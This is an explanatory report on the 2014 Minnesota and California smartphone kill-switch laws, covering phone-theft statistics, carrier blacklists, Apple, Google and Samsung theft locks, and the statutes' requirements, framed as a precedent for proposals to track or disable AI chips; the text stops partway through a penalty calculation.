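# Smartphone kill-switch laws and what they imply for remotely disabling AI chips

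## What problem were phone kill switches meant to solve?

A smartphone kill switch is a feature that can remotely make a phone unusable, so that nobody will buy it from a thief. In 2014 Minnesota, followed by California, became the first US states to require antitheft features on new smartphones. Minnesota's governor, Mark Dayton, presented his state's law as an answer to violent phone thefts, according to Digital Trends' *Phones sold in Minnesota will soon require a 'kill switch,' like California*. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 325F.698* (2025) still requires any new smartphone made on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in the state to come with antitheft functions or be able to download them, free of charge.

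California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed Senate Bill 962 on August 25, 2014. The law covers phones made on or after July 1, 2015. Each phone must have a lock that its authorized user, usually the owner, can turn on and later reverse, and it must prompt the owner to turn the lock on during setup. *California Governor Signs Landmark Leno Bill Addressing Smartphone Theft* (Nathan, 2014) described that prompt as a national first.

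Both laws require manufacturers to build in protection that keeps working after the sale, and California's specifically requires a way to disable the phone. Buyers accepted this, and theft locks are now an ordinary part of owning a phone. That makes the laws an obvious precedent for proposals to track or disable advanced AI chips, such as the Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025 that would require checks on where exported chips are. How good a precedent they are depends partly on their purpose, which was narrow, since they were meant to stop street robbery.

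### The robberies of 2012 and 2013

Robbery is theft by force or threat, so lawmakers could treat stolen phones as a public safety problem, not just a property one. Many of the robberies were quick and public. One thief grabbed an iPhone from a bus rider who was talking on it. A gunman in Oakland took the iPhone of Dan Kalb, a city council candidate who had just attended a neighborhood anti-crime meeting, according to *Thefts of cell phones rise rapidly nationwide*, an Associated Press story of October 2012. In New York, officers called the trend "Apple-picking". According to police spokesman Paul Browne, cited in *New efforts to curb cellphone theft* (Collins, 2013), crime in the city rose 3 percent in 2012, mostly because of more than 15,000 thefts of Apple products, and would have fallen 1 percent without them.

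Phones attracted thieves because they could be resold for a lot of money. A police lieutenant said in *Cellphone thefts grow, but the industry looks the other way*, a New York Times story carried by NDTV, that a thief in San Francisco could get $400 to $500 in cash for a new iPhone. The iPhone 5 then cost $650 without a contract. The Office of Justice Programs (2013), part of the US Justice Department, put the price of used iPhones at $50 to $400 in the United States and as much as $2,000 overseas.

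California lawmakers argued for kill switches mainly by citing the share of robberies that involved smartphones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) opens with findings that smartphone thefts made up 30 to 40 percent of robberies in many major cities, a figure it credits to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. It also cites the San Francisco district attorney's figure for that city, more than 50 percent of all robberies in 2012. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 962* (2014), the analysis senators had when the bill returned for its last vote, adds a figure of 75 percent for Oakland that is not in the statute.

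These numbers came largely from people who wanted the law. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, was the bill's official sponsor and a leader of the prosecutors' campaign for kill switches. His office supplied the San Francisco figure and summarized the reports behind the Oakland one. The FCC's range dates from April 2012, when its chairman announced measures against phone theft alongside the police chiefs of New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The text of that announcement, in GPS World's *FCC Announces Initiatives to Combat Smartphone and Data Theft*, refers to robberies involving cell phones of any kind, but the California findings applied the range to smartphones.

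Supporters also used the figures loosely. In February 2014, San Francisco's police chief put the city's share at about 60 percent, and Oakland's mayor repeated the 75 percent figure, according to CBS News' *Calif. Leaders Push For Smartphone 'Kill Switch'*. Three months later, the bill's author, State Senator Mark Leno, told the Senate that the share was two in three for San Francisco and only one in four for Oakland, KQED reported. Some of the disagreement arises because the sources counted different things. East Bay Express' *California May Become the First State to Require Kill Switches in Smartphones* gives Oakland's 75 percent as a share of street robberies, which leaves out hold-ups of shops and homes. The Oakland Police Department's *Oakland Police Make Arrests and Police Chief Whent Signs Smart Phones Initiatived* puts the share at more than 80 percent of street robberies, but includes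 tablets and laptops.

In 2014, an FCC working group looked for official statistics on phone theft and found none for the United States or any other country, Mobile World Live reported. The group estimated that at least a tenth of US thefts and robberies involved a mobile device, according to eWeek's *FCC Asks Wireless Carriers to Help Cut Smartphone Thefts by Q1 2015*. This estimate is consistent with the big-city figures because it covers the whole country and includes thefts without force, but it shows that the cities in the findings were far from typical.

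The figures also count robberies in which the thief took both a wallet and a phone, and might have robbed the victim for the wallet alone. So even if half of robberies involve phones, making stolen phones worthless would not necessarily halve the number of robberies. The evidence for an upward trend is stronger than for any single percentage. In Washington, 54 percent more robberies involved phones in 2011 than in 2007. In San Francisco, the share of robberies involving phones rose from 36 percent to nearly half in a year.

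### Blacklists and why they fell short

Carriers, the companies that run mobile networks, already had a remedy. Every handset has a 15-digit serial number, its IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity), by which it identifies itself to a network. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, compares it to the identification number of a car. It is separate from the SIM card, the removable card that tells the network which customer to bill. A thief can throw away the SIM card and put in another, and the IMEI stays the same. Blacklisting uses that fact:

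1. The owner reports the theft to the carrier, which suspends service to the SIM card and puts the handset's IMEI on a list of stolen phones.
2. The carrier sends its list, typically once a day, to a database run by the GSMA, the international trade association of mobile operators.
3. Other participating carriers download the combined list and load it into their own networks.
4. When anyone switches the phone on, it transmits its IMEI. The network looks the number up, finds it on the list and refuses to connect the phone.

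Carriers have been able to pool lists in this way since 1996, but the four largest in the United States agreed to do so only in April 2012. Their trade association, CTIA (2012), promised a shared list for phones on the older GSM standard by the end of October 2012 and one for newer LTE phones by November 2013. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York predicted that the scheme would make a stolen phone "the equivalent of an empty wallet", as eWeek reported.

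By May 2013 police were telling reporters that the blacklist had not worked. A blacklist stops a stolen phone only on networks whose carriers check it, and few did. Farrell cites a 2012 count in which just eight countries had every network connected and sharing data daily, with some networks connected in 16 more. The GSMA described wider participation, with nearly 100 companies in 43 countries, but a stolen phone can still be sold in a country where one carrier blocks it if other carriers there will connect it. Even in the United States, some smaller carriers did not block stolen phones, according to the FCC's *Report of Technological Advisory Council (TAC) Subcommittee on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2015), written by a panel that included carriers, manufacturers and police.

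The list was also weak because it included only phones whose owners reported the theft. Farrell calls this a public goods problem. Reporting a theft helps everyone by making phones a little less worth stealing, but a victim without insurance gets almost nothing from doing it.

Thieves could also change the number. With the right software, a dealer in stolen phones could replace the blacklisted IMEI with one copied from a legitimate phone, and the network would let the handset on. Farrell cites a 2008 estimate that at least 5 percent of phones in use in Britain, and perhaps 8 percent, had altered numbers, though Britain had made the practice a crime in 2002. It was not a federal crime in the United States. Schumer introduced a bill with a five-year prison sentence for it, according to MPR News' *Across the US, thefts of cellphones rising rapidly* (2012). But Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier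 Foundation, a civil liberties group, defended changing the number as a way to avoid being tracked. Networks can detect copied numbers by looking for two phones with the same IMEI. Vodafone Ireland searched for duplicates and blocked them, but Farrell does not report that other networks did the same.

Police most often blamed exports for the blacklist's weakness, but this explanation has the thinnest evidence. San Francisco cases pointed to buyers in Mexico, Vietnam and China. Farrell found only one attempt to measure the traffic, in which the British carrier O2 asked foreign networks to look for calls made on phones from the UK blacklist. The calls turned up around the world, but the work was already old by 2015. Farrell also cautions that researchers found far less smuggling of stolen cars out of Britain than commentators had expected. New York police said that about 75 percent of stolen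 devices stayed in the city. If that is roughly right, unreported thefts and altered numbers probably weakened the American blacklist more than foreign buyers did.

The police also reached their verdict early, in May 2013, when the shared GSM list was about seven months old and the LTE list was still six months away. Jamie Hastings, a CTIA vice president, reasonably asked for time to carry out the plan everyone had agreed on. But two years after the LTE deadline, the 2015 panel still listed unreported thefts and carriers that did not take part among the gaps.

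### Making the phone worthless

Criminologists use the term "benefit denial" for preventing theft by making the stolen object worthless to the thief. Blacklisting and the kill switch were both attempts to do this. Arrest and punishment instead raise the risk of stealing, but leave the phone as valuable as before.

New York police set up a smartphone squad, sent out officers as decoys carrying their own iPhones, and ran stings against buyers of stolen ones, but there were too many thefts to handle. When a teenager stole Rose Cha's iPhone at a Bronx bus stop in March 2013, it was the third such theft Cha had reported, and for the third time the police said they could not help. Leno argued that California's penalties for robbery were already severe and that the agencies enforcing them were overwhelmed, so the law should instead reduce the resale value of stolen phones. Gascón made the same argument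 as a prosecutor, citing the time and public money each case took.

Car security was an encouraging precedent for preventing phone theft. Ruda, Bradon and Halpern (2014), in *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft*, say better security played an important part in the steep fall in British car theft since the early 1990s. Farrell puts the fall in car theft at around three-quarters in many advanced countries, and notes that manufacturers often had to be shamed or forced into fitting security equipment.

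Unlike a car immobilizer, which stops the thief on the spot, a phone lock matters only after the robbery. It can prevent a robbery only if the thief expects the phone to be worthless, and a thief cannot see whether a stranger's phone has its lock on. Suppose an unlocked phone sells for $400 and a locked one for nothing. If one phone in five has its lock on, the average theft brings in $320, and if four in five do, it brings in $80. California used this reasoning, without the numbers, in its findings to explain why the lock had to be on nearly every phone and why the phone should prompt owners to enable it.

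A kill switch can deter theft even if thieves can bypass it. Kevin Mahaffey of the mobile security firm Lookout expected thieves to find workarounds, but thought they would steal far fewer phones if reactivating one took enough time and money.

### Locating, erasing, barring and disabling

Public discussion in these years often confused four things that an owner or a carrier can do to a missing phone. For example, Washington's mayor and police chief urged victims to have their carriers "brick" stolen phones. The word suggests that the device stops working, but the carrier disconnected it from service. The differences matter because only some of these measures take away what the thief wants.

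Apple's Find My iPhone showed owners their phone's location on a map, but it lost track of the phone as soon as the thief switched it off or cut its internet connection. Even when tracking works, it helps people recover the phone and arrest the thief but doesn't lower the phone's resale price.

Erasing a stolen phone protects the owner's photographs, messages and passwords but leaves the handset working. It may even save the thief some work, because middlemen in San Francisco routinely wiped stolen phones before selling them. Wiping the phones also made it harder for police to prove where they had come from.

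A blacklist bars a phone from a network, but the phone itself still works. It can run apps over Wi-Fi and make calls through any carrier that does not check the list.

A kill switch, strictly speaking, makes the phone itself unusable. Only the authorized user can make calls, send texts, browse or run apps on it, even if a carrier in another country hasn't joined a database. Gascón wanted a stolen phone to be inoperable "in any configuration or carrier", and predicted that this would make the database moot. Farrell was less sure. The American bills required that owners be able to reactivate a phone they recovered, and Farrell suspected that a thief with the right software might be able to do the same.

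## How is a stolen phone disabled, and who controls the lock?

An owner has two defenses against a phone thief. The owner can send the phone a command after the theft, but this works only if the phone receives it. The phone can also have a lock that turns on when the owner first sets it up and stops anyone else from setting it up again. The lock does more to make a stolen phone hard to resell, because it works even if the owner never sends a command, although the term "kill switch" suggests the command.

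### Activation Lock from setup to recovery

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 with iOS 7. At first it covered only owners who had chosen to turn on Find My iPhone. Apple made the lock the default a year later, in iOS 8.

Today, a new owner turns on the lock by signing in to an Apple Account, the login for all of Apple's services. Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices* explains that if the phone's location services are on, signing in turns on Find My, the current version of the phone-finding service, and Find My turns on Activation Lock. Apple then records on its activation servers that the phone belongs with this account. After that, anyone who wants to turn off Find My, erase the phone or reactivate it needs the account password or the phone's passcode. Many owners will not notice the lock until they sell the phone.

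The owner of a stolen iPhone can mark it as lost in the Find My app on another device, or by signing in to Apple's website from any browser. The website doesn't require a two-factor code, which helps if the code would have gone to the missing phone. According to Apple's *Use Lost Mode in Find Devices on iCloud.com*, the phone then locks with its existing passcode, or with a new one the owner chooses if it had none. Apple suspends the payment cards stored on the phone, and the owner can see its location on a map. The screen can show a message and a number to call, and anyone who finds the phone can still answer incoming calls.

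The owner can also erase the phone remotely, but erasing it does not free it for resale, because Activation Lock still ties it to the owner's account. The erased phone returns to its setup screens, where whoever holds it must choose a Wi-Fi network. The phone then requests an activation certificate, a digital permit, from an Apple server. If Apple's records link the phone to an account, the phone prompts for that account's login. Setup can't continue without a valid certificate, according to *Activation Lock security* in Apple's security guide.

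The owner can easily end Lost Mode, either by entering the passcode on the phone or with a click on the website. If someone has erased the phone, the owner signs in with the old account and sets the phone up as usual. The lock screen shows a few characters of the account name, in case the owner has several accounts. The lock doesn't damage the phone and can be reversed, though the word "bricking" suggests otherwise.

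An owner can also remove the lock by removing the phone from their account on the web, even when the phone is offline and in somebody else's hands, according to Apple's *How to remove Activation Lock*. A seller who forgets to do this leaves the buyer with a phone that will not start, so Apple tells buyers to refuse any used iPhone that still shows the lock screen.

### Which steps need a connection

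A thief can delay the owner's commands by keeping the phone offline. Cellcom's *Apple Devices* (2023), a set of instructions from a US carrier, warns that a remote erase or lock-screen message won't take effect until the phone next connects to the internet. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a police commander told British members of Parliament that London gangs quickly wrap stolen phones in foil or Faraday bags to block radio signals.

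| Step | Who or what starts it | Does the phone need a connection? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking the phone to an account | The owner, at setup | Yes | Creates the standing lock |
| Lost Mode | The owner, after the theft | Yes, and the command waits until there is one | Remote command |
| Remote erase | The owner, after the theft | Yes, and the command waits until there is one | Remote command |
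| Screen passcode | The phone, whenever its screen locks | No | Standing lock |
| Activation check after an erase | Anyone who tries to set up the phone | Yes, and setup stops without one | Standing lock |
| Removing the phone from the account | The owner, on the web | No | Ends the standing lock |

A thief cannot avoid the activation check by keeping an erased iPhone offline, because the phone must contact Apple to get the certificate it needs to work. Unlike a blacklist, the check is the same in every country and works even if nobody reports the theft.

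However, the check applies only when someone activates or restores the phone. A thief who snatches a phone while its owner is using it can use it until the screen locks. A thief who has also watched the owner type the passcode can enter it instead of the account password at several of the steps above. Thieves also send victims messages meant to trick or frighten them into removing the phone from their accounts.

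### Samsung's and Google's versions

Samsung's Reactivation Lock requires the owner's Samsung account after a hard reset, which restores a phone to its factory state. On April 4, 2014, Samsung announced that it would include the lock on Galaxy S5 models sold by Verizon and U.S. Cellular (*Samsung adding anti-theft solutions to smartphones*, 2014). The lock was free and preinstalled but switched off by default. The prosecutors campaigning for kill switches welcomed it as a step forward but objected that owners had to opt in, "thereby limiting the ubiquity and effectiveness of the solution" (Carrier Management, 2014).

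Google's lock reached many more brands because most phone makers other than Apple, including Samsung, use Google's Android system. Google began rolling out Android 5.1, with a new theft lock, on March 9, 2015 (Linshi, 2015). The lock, which Google calls Factory Reset Protection, now turns on by default when the owner adds a Google account to the phone (BlackBerry, *Managing factory reset protection for Android Enterprise and Android Management devices*). Google also advises owners to set a screen lock.

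Apple and Google keep the record of ownership in different places. Apple keeps it on a server, so erasing the phone cannot touch it. An Android phone creates a key when the owner adds the account and stores the key in a protected part of its own memory, away from the user's files, as Tom's Guide's *Google wants to make it impossible for thieves to sell stolen Android* describes. What happens to the key depends on how someone resets the phone:

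- A reset from the settings menu removes the key. The phone asks for the screen lock first, so it treats this as the owner's own decision.
- A reset with the phone's buttons, or from a distance through Google's phone-finding service, leaves the key in place. After a reset with the buttons, the next user has to enter the old screen lock or sign in to a Google account that was on the phone. After a remote reset, Google's *Help prevent others from using your device without permission* mentions only the account login.

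Someone who can't supply what the phone asks for cannot use it at all, according to the same help page.

Keeping the lock on the phone makes it easier to bypass. Apple's check happens on a server that a thief never handles, but the Android lock depends heavily on software on the phone itself, and for years people found ways to get past the setup screens. Android 15, released in 2024, closed some of these routes. Android Authority found that until the owner signs in, a phone now blocks new Google accounts, new screen locks and new apps, even if someone has skipped setup. In 2025, Google announced further restrictions.

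### Why coverage matters

The prosecutors' complaint about Samsung's opt-in lock comes down to what the average theft brings in, and a locked phone still has some value to a thief. Assume, purely for illustration, that a working stolen phone fetches $300 and a locked one $60 for its parts. If a share *p* of phones have the lock on, the average theft brings in:

300 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p* = 300 − 240*p* dollars

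If 20 percent of phones have the lock turned on, which an opt-in feature might reach, a thief can expect to make $252 from a stolen phone, not much less than before the lock existed. The owners who turned it on get little benefit, because thieves will keep robbing people and discover the lock afterwards. The expected amount falls to $108 at 80 percent coverage and $72 at 95 percent.

By the same formula, a theft would still bring in $60 even if every phone had the lock on. Once coverage is high, reducing the value of the parts is more useful than raising coverage further. With 95 percent of phones locked, cutting the price of a locked phone from $60 to $20 would lower the thief's expected return from $72 to $34.

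Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to the same parliamentary committee reports that over 90 percent of UK iPhone users have Find My turned on. At that coverage and the illustrative prices, a stolen iPhone should be worth less than $84. Yet London police told the committee that stolen phones were selling for £300 to £400. These were expensive phones, costing £1,000 or more new, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Either buyers were finding ways to use locked phones, or the parts were worth far more than the example assumes.

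### Protections added since 2024

The newest features are mainly aimed at thieves who have an unlocked phone or know the passcode. Apple added Stolen Device Protection to iOS 17.3 in early 2024. It applies when the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work. For actions such as viewing saved passwords, erasing the phone or turning off Lost Mode, the phone requires a face or fingerprint scan and will not accept the passcode instead. For more serious changes, such as a new account password or a new passcode, it requires a scan, an hour's wait and then a second scan. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* says the wait gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. Nobody can turn off Find My while the protection is on.

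For two years owners had to turn on Stolen Device Protection themselves. In June 2025 Apple told the committee that more than 55 percent of eligible UK devices had it on, which is high for a new optional feature but far below the figure for Find My. Apple changed the setting in iOS 26.4, in spring 2026. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reported that the feature would be on by default, and reporting on the finished version supports this. 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* describes the feature as already on by default for ordinary users and says Apple extended this to company phones in the next update. *iOS 26.4* (2026), a blog post, disputed MacRumors' account based on a screenshot of the test version, which showed a large "Turn On" button above a small "Not Now", so owners could still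 decline.

The blogger had been wrongly locked out before and planned to decline the feature anyway, thinking it "more likely to burn me than save me". Stricter locks do increase the risk of locking out honest owners, and some will switch the lock off to avoid it.

Google's additions rely more on the phone detecting the theft. Theft Detection Lock uses motion sensors and other signals to recognize a snatch, and locks the screen at once. According to InternetUA's *Якщо смартфон украдуть, Android сам його заблокує* (2026), Offline Device Lock locks the screen soon after a phone loses its connection, and needs no network to do it. It therefore works against foil and Faraday bags. Remote Lock lets an owner lock a phone from a web page in any browser. Identity Check, which Google introduced in early 2025, resembles Apple's protection because it requires a fingerprint or face scan for certain actions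 outside trusted places.

*New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026) announced longer waits after wrong guesses at the screen lock, and an optional security question to stop a stranger from using Remote Lock on someone else's phone. It also reported that Google had turned on Theft Detection Lock and Remote Lock by default, but only on new phones activated in Brazil. In June 2025, Samsung was extending such features to older Galaxy models and still urging customers to turn them on (Samsung, 2025). Apple was testing its own feature for detecting when a phone is snatched in September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.2 beta reveals iPhone anti-theft AutoLock* (2026).

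Most of these features lock only the screen. A screen lock alone protects the owner's bank account and messages more than it lowers the phone's resale price. But a thief who cannot get past the screen has to erase the phone to sell it as a working one, and erasing it triggers Activation Lock or Factory Reset Protection.

### The owner's power and the maker's power

The owner decides when to mark an iPhone as lost, erase it or release it, but Apple runs the system that carries out those decisions. Every iPhone, stolen or not, has to contact Apple whenever someone activates or restores it. Apple could therefore technically refuse a certificate to any iPhone at its next activation. The owner controls the lock because Apple's policy is to follow the owner's instructions.

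Apple can already remove the lock itself. An owner who has forgotten the login can request this by sending proof of purchase. Since 2021 Apple has taken these requests through a web form and reviewed them case by case, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021). If Apple agrees, it erases everything on the phone, so an impostor with a forged receipt might gain a working phone but not the owner's data.

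When an employer owns a phone, the technology is much the same as on a privately owned one, but Apple takes instructions from the employer instead of the person carrying it. Apple's guidance for organizations explains that the employer's management software can contact Apple's servers directly to lock or unlock the phone without involving the user. An administrator can also put the phone into a managed form of Lost Mode and locate it even if location services are off. Only an administrator can end that mode, and the employee learns afterwards that the phone's location was collected.

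Google has less direct control over the Android lock, because the key is stored on the phone and the phone enforces the lock. Google's servers confirm the account password, but the owner can unlock the phone with the old screen lock instead.

In Britain, police and members of Parliament have pressed phone makers to use their servers to refuse service to any phone reported as stolen, identified by its IMEI, even if the owner had never turned on a lock. The makers clearly had some of the information needed to do this. Around 2024, London's Metropolitan Police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones, and the companies were able to report which countries the phones had reconnected in.

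Unlike Activation Lock, such a block could not be undone with the owner's password alone, so the makers would need a way to check reports and correct false ones. At the June 2025 hearing, Apple's representative objected that criminals might gain the power to delete people's accounts and use it for blackmail, LBC reported. Google's representative was open to discussing the idea but thought the industry had to decide together that it was safe. In written evidence submitted the same month, Apple took a softer position, saying it was considering how a block might work. In October 2025 the committee's chair accused the companies of failing to adopt technical measures that would make stolen phones less valuable, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

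Under a June 2026 agreement, Apple and the Metropolitan Police share the identifiers of stolen phones and track whether the phones come back into use. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* says Apple has also changed its security system worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse, but does not explain the change. Its most encouraging result is that "a significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but it gives no figure. The police have still asked the government to prepare a law setting minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in the UK effectively unusable.

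## What do the Minnesota and California laws require?

Both laws place duties on the companies that make and sell phones but not on owners, who can leave the theft lock off permanently. Minnesota's requirement is two sentences long and does not define the feature it calls for. California's specifies what the lock must do, how the phone must offer it, and who may turn it off.

| | Minnesota | California |
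|---|---|---|
| Act | Chapter 241, signed May 14, 2014 | SB 962, signed August 25, 2014 |
| Place in the code | Minnesota Statutes 325F.698 | Business and Professions Code 22761 |
| Phones covered | New smartphones made on or after July 1, 2015 | The same, except some models that predate 2015 |
| Required feature | "Antitheft functionality", undefined | A lock that disables calls, texts, web browsing and apps for an unauthorized user |
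| How the owner gets it | Preloaded or downloadable | On the phone at the time of sale, with a prompt at setup |
| Price | Free | Not mentioned |
| Hard reset | Not mentioned | The lock must survive it |
| Reversal | Not mentioned | The authorized user must be able to restore the phone |
| Opting out | Not mentioned | Only the authorized user, or someone that user picks |
| Emergency calls | Not mentioned | The lock need not block them |
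| Penalty for selling a phone without the feature | None in the section | $500 to $2,500 per phone, if the seller knew |
| Who can sue over a breach | Not mentioned | Public lawyers only |
| City and county rules | Not mentioned | Barred |
| Used phones | Separate rules for dealers | Exempt |

### Minnesota's undefined feature

The first of two articles in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* requires that each new phone be "equipped with preloaded antitheft functionality or be capable of downloading that functionality". The act does not define "antitheft functionality" or use the words "kill switch". The article does not require the feature to disable the phone, survive a hard reset or prompt the owner to turn it on.

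MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* quotes Sean Hollister of The Verge, who called the law toothless for this reason. His criticism is a fair reading of the text. A free app that shows a missing phone on a map is arguably antitheft functionality, and any phone with an app store can download one. On that reading, most smartphones on sale in 2014 already complied.

The first House version was much stricter. As introduced by Representative Joe Atkins, the bill, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, required every smartphone sold in the state from January 1, 2015, to have a kill switch that would:

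- erase all saved data;
- make the phone "completely inoperable" on any carrier's network in the world;
- stop anyone from reactivating or reprogramming the phone without a passcode or similar authorization;
- disable the phone even if it was switched off or the thief had removed the SIM card;
- be reversible if the owner recovered the phone.

Makers and carriers would have been jointly liable for compliance. A carrier that served a phone without the switch would have had to insure it against theft for free, on terms set by the state's commerce commissioner.

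No phone could do all of this. A command cannot reach a phone that is switched off, for instance. By late March, the House had a less demanding version, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1952* (2014), which required technology "designed to" disable the phone's core functions. The passcode now had to hold after the phone was restarted, which a lock already in place can do. The phone would lock the owner's data instead of erasing it, and a police officer with a valid search warrant could still get access. The bill kept the free insurance and the joint liability.

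None of that language became law, because the House passed the Senate's bill instead. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1740* (2014) already had the short, undefined requirement. It also had a sentence allowing a third party to use the antitheft feature only with the account holder's consent. On May 8 the House deleted that sentence without replacing it, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2014), and the Senate then accepted the House's changes. Minnesota's law therefore doesn't specify what the feature does or who may trigger it.

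### How the industry filled the gap

The act largely let the industry define antitheft functionality. It gave phone makers, operating system providers and carriers until January 15, 2015, to describe the baseline tool they would use to comply and how people with disabilities could operate it.

Seventeen companies, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the four largest carriers, responded with the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*. For the baseline tool, they reproduced a voluntary commitment that the carriers' group CTIA had announced a month before Governor Dayton signed the act. The commitment was to provide a free tool that could erase the owner's data, make the phone inoperable to an unauthorized user, restore a recovered phone and, only "to the extent technologically feasible", prevent reactivation.

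The tools they listed offered different levels of protection. Apple listed Activation Lock, and Samsung listed its opt-in Reactivation Lock. Google listed the ability to locate, lock and erase a phone remotely, but not Factory Reset Protection, which was not yet available. Microsoft promised reset protection by July 2015. Any of these tools could qualify as antitheft functionality in Minnesota, but a tool that only located, locked and erased phones would not have met California's standard.

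### The rules for used-phone dealers

Minnesota's second article is longer and far more specific. It targets shops where a thief might sell a phone that still works. It took effect on July 1, 2014, a year before the phone requirement (MPR News, *6 laws that take effect this week in Minnesota*, 2014).

A dealer must record each used phone it buys, along with the seller's name, address and photo ID number. The seller must sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the phone is not stolen. The dealer must keep these records for three years, film the faces of people who sell phones in person, and refuse to buy from anyone under 18. It must pay by electronic transfer or by a check mailed to a specific address, so sellers can't get cash on the spot. ISRI's *Kill Switch Bills and Laws Spread in 2014* (2014) noted that these rules resemble those scrap dealers face under metal theft laws. That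 resemblance is probably why ISRI, a scrap recyclers' association, was following the bills.

Police with probable cause to believe that a phone is stolen can order the dealer not to sell it for 30 days. They must confirm the order in writing within 72 hours. *Act Summary* (Eleff, 2014), a guide from the House's research department, incorrectly gives this deadline as 30 days. A dealer who intentionally breaks the rules commits a misdemeanor. This is the only penalty the act creates for companies, and it does not apply to makers or shops that sell new phones without antitheft functionality. Any action against them would have to rest on another law.

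The dealer rules also have large gaps. They exempt pawnbrokers, who have their own chapter of state law, and trade-in programs run by carriers and manufacturers. Online marketplaces that never take possession of the phones do not have to keep records.

### The mistake about tablets

Minnesota's kill switch law excludes tablets by name, as well as laptops, e-readers and basic "feature" phones. MPR News' *Dayton signs expungement, kill switch bills* (2014), the Associated Press' *MN "kill switch" bill signed into law* and the ABA Journal's *1st law in US requiring cellphones to have 'kill switch' is enacted* all wrongly said that it covered tablets.

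The confusion probably began on May 8, the day the House voted. Atkins offered a definition of "smart phone" that did not exclude tablets, and the House adopted it. Atkins later withdrew it and offered one that excluded them, which became law. A Star Tribune story from that evening, *House backs smartphone kill switch proposal* (2014), still described the bill as covering tablets with a cellular connection.

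However, the exclusion applies only to the rule for new phones. The dealer rules use a different term, "wireless communications device", which the act borrows from another chapter of state law, so reports that dealers could no longer pay cash for used tablets may have been correct. The Associated Press made a second mistake when it reported that owners would disable a stolen phone by contacting their carrier, since the act does not give carriers that role.

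### California's requirements, one by one

California's bill also became milder in the legislature, which amended it seven times according to LegiScan's *CA SB962* (2014), but the final law still describes a working theft lock. It calls the lock a "technological solution" that can be hardware, software or both. Either the manufacturer or the operating system provider can supply it, so a company making Android phones can rely on Google's lock.

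California's final law requires the phone to ask the authorized user to enable the lock during the first setup, but the user can decline. The bill's original text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB962* (2014), would have barred shops from selling a phone unless the lock was already on.

The lock must be able to stop an unauthorized user from using the phone's essential features, which are making calls, sending texts, browsing the internet and using apps that depend on it. These are the functions a buyer of a stolen phone would pay for. The requirement applies only after someone has triggered the lock and the phone has received the signal, so a maker does not break the law if a thief keeps the phone offline.

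*Hard reset.* An enabled lock must survive a hard reset and an operating system downgrade, in which a thief installs an older version that may lack the lock. It must also prevent anyone but an authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network. This is the most technically demanding part of the law.

The lock must be reversible, so that an authorized user who gets the phone back can restore everything the lock disabled. A switch that permanently destroyed the phone would not meet the legal requirement, even though it would deter thieves at least as well.

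*Opting out.* The authorized user can decline the lock at setup or turn it off at any later time. Only that user, or someone the user has specifically chosen, may do this. A shop assistant can therefore turn off the lock for a customer who asks, but a shop cannot turn it off on every phone before sale. The original bill barred retailers from turning off the lock at all. It also barred carriers from using contract terms that required or encouraged customers to disable the lock, but the final law has no such ban.

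The law does not define "authorized user". The original bill used the term "rightful owner", which is clearer for a phone bought for personal use but awkward for one that an employer owns and an employee carries. "Authorized user" can cover both the employer and the employee, but it does not settle which of them decides.

The essential features do not include calling or texting 911, receiving emergency alerts, or calling an emergency number that the owner chose in advance, so a locked phone can still do all of these and comply. The law also does not require a lock that would conflict with other state or federal duties on 911 service and public alerts, so a maker could not use the antitheft rule to justify blocking emergency calls.

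*Exemptions.* California excludes the same kinds of device as Minnesota, including tablets. It also exempts phones resold secondhand, phones pledged as collateral for a loan, and any model introduced before January 1, 2015, that its maker could not reasonably reengineer to support the lock. A 2014 model with old hardware could therefore still be made and sold without the lock.

Cities and counties may not impose their own requirements for such locks on makers, operating system providers, carriers or retailers. Companies may offer extra antitheft services. Government requests to cut off service through the lock are subject to an existing state law.

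### Why the lock had to be ubiquitous

The legislature declared in its findings that antitheft technology must be "ubiquitous" to be effective, because thieves cannot tell which phones have it turned on. "Ubiquitous" could mean that every phone has a lock available or that every phone has one turned on, and only the second reduces what a thief can expect to earn. The original bill would have required shops to sell phones with the lock turned on. The final law guarantees only that new phones have the lock, and relies on owners to accept the prompt to use it. It also leaves out phones made before July 2015, so even if every buyer had accepted the prompt, coverage would have risen only as people replaced their old phones.

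Still, the prompt improves on Minnesota's approach, under which an owner might have to know that an antitheft app exists, find it and install it. In California the phone must prompt every new owner, including those who have never thought about theft. Makers can go further, as Apple did when it made Activation Lock the default in iOS 8, about a month after Governor Brown signed the law.

### What is mandatory, and for whom

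California requires the maker or operating system provider to supply a lock with all the properties above, and the phone must offer it at setup. Retailers may not knowingly sell a new phone that lacks it. In Minnesota, a company can comply by making some free antitheft feature available for download.

Both laws require manufacturers to make the lock available but place no duties on owners. A California owner can refuse the lock, or accept it and turn it off later, without giving a reason. Neither state requires owners to report a theft or trigger the lock after one.

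### The penalty in California

A retailer that knowingly sells a phone in breach of the law can face a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Suppose a chain of shops knowingly sells 200 phones without the required lock:

200 × $500 = $100,000 at the least

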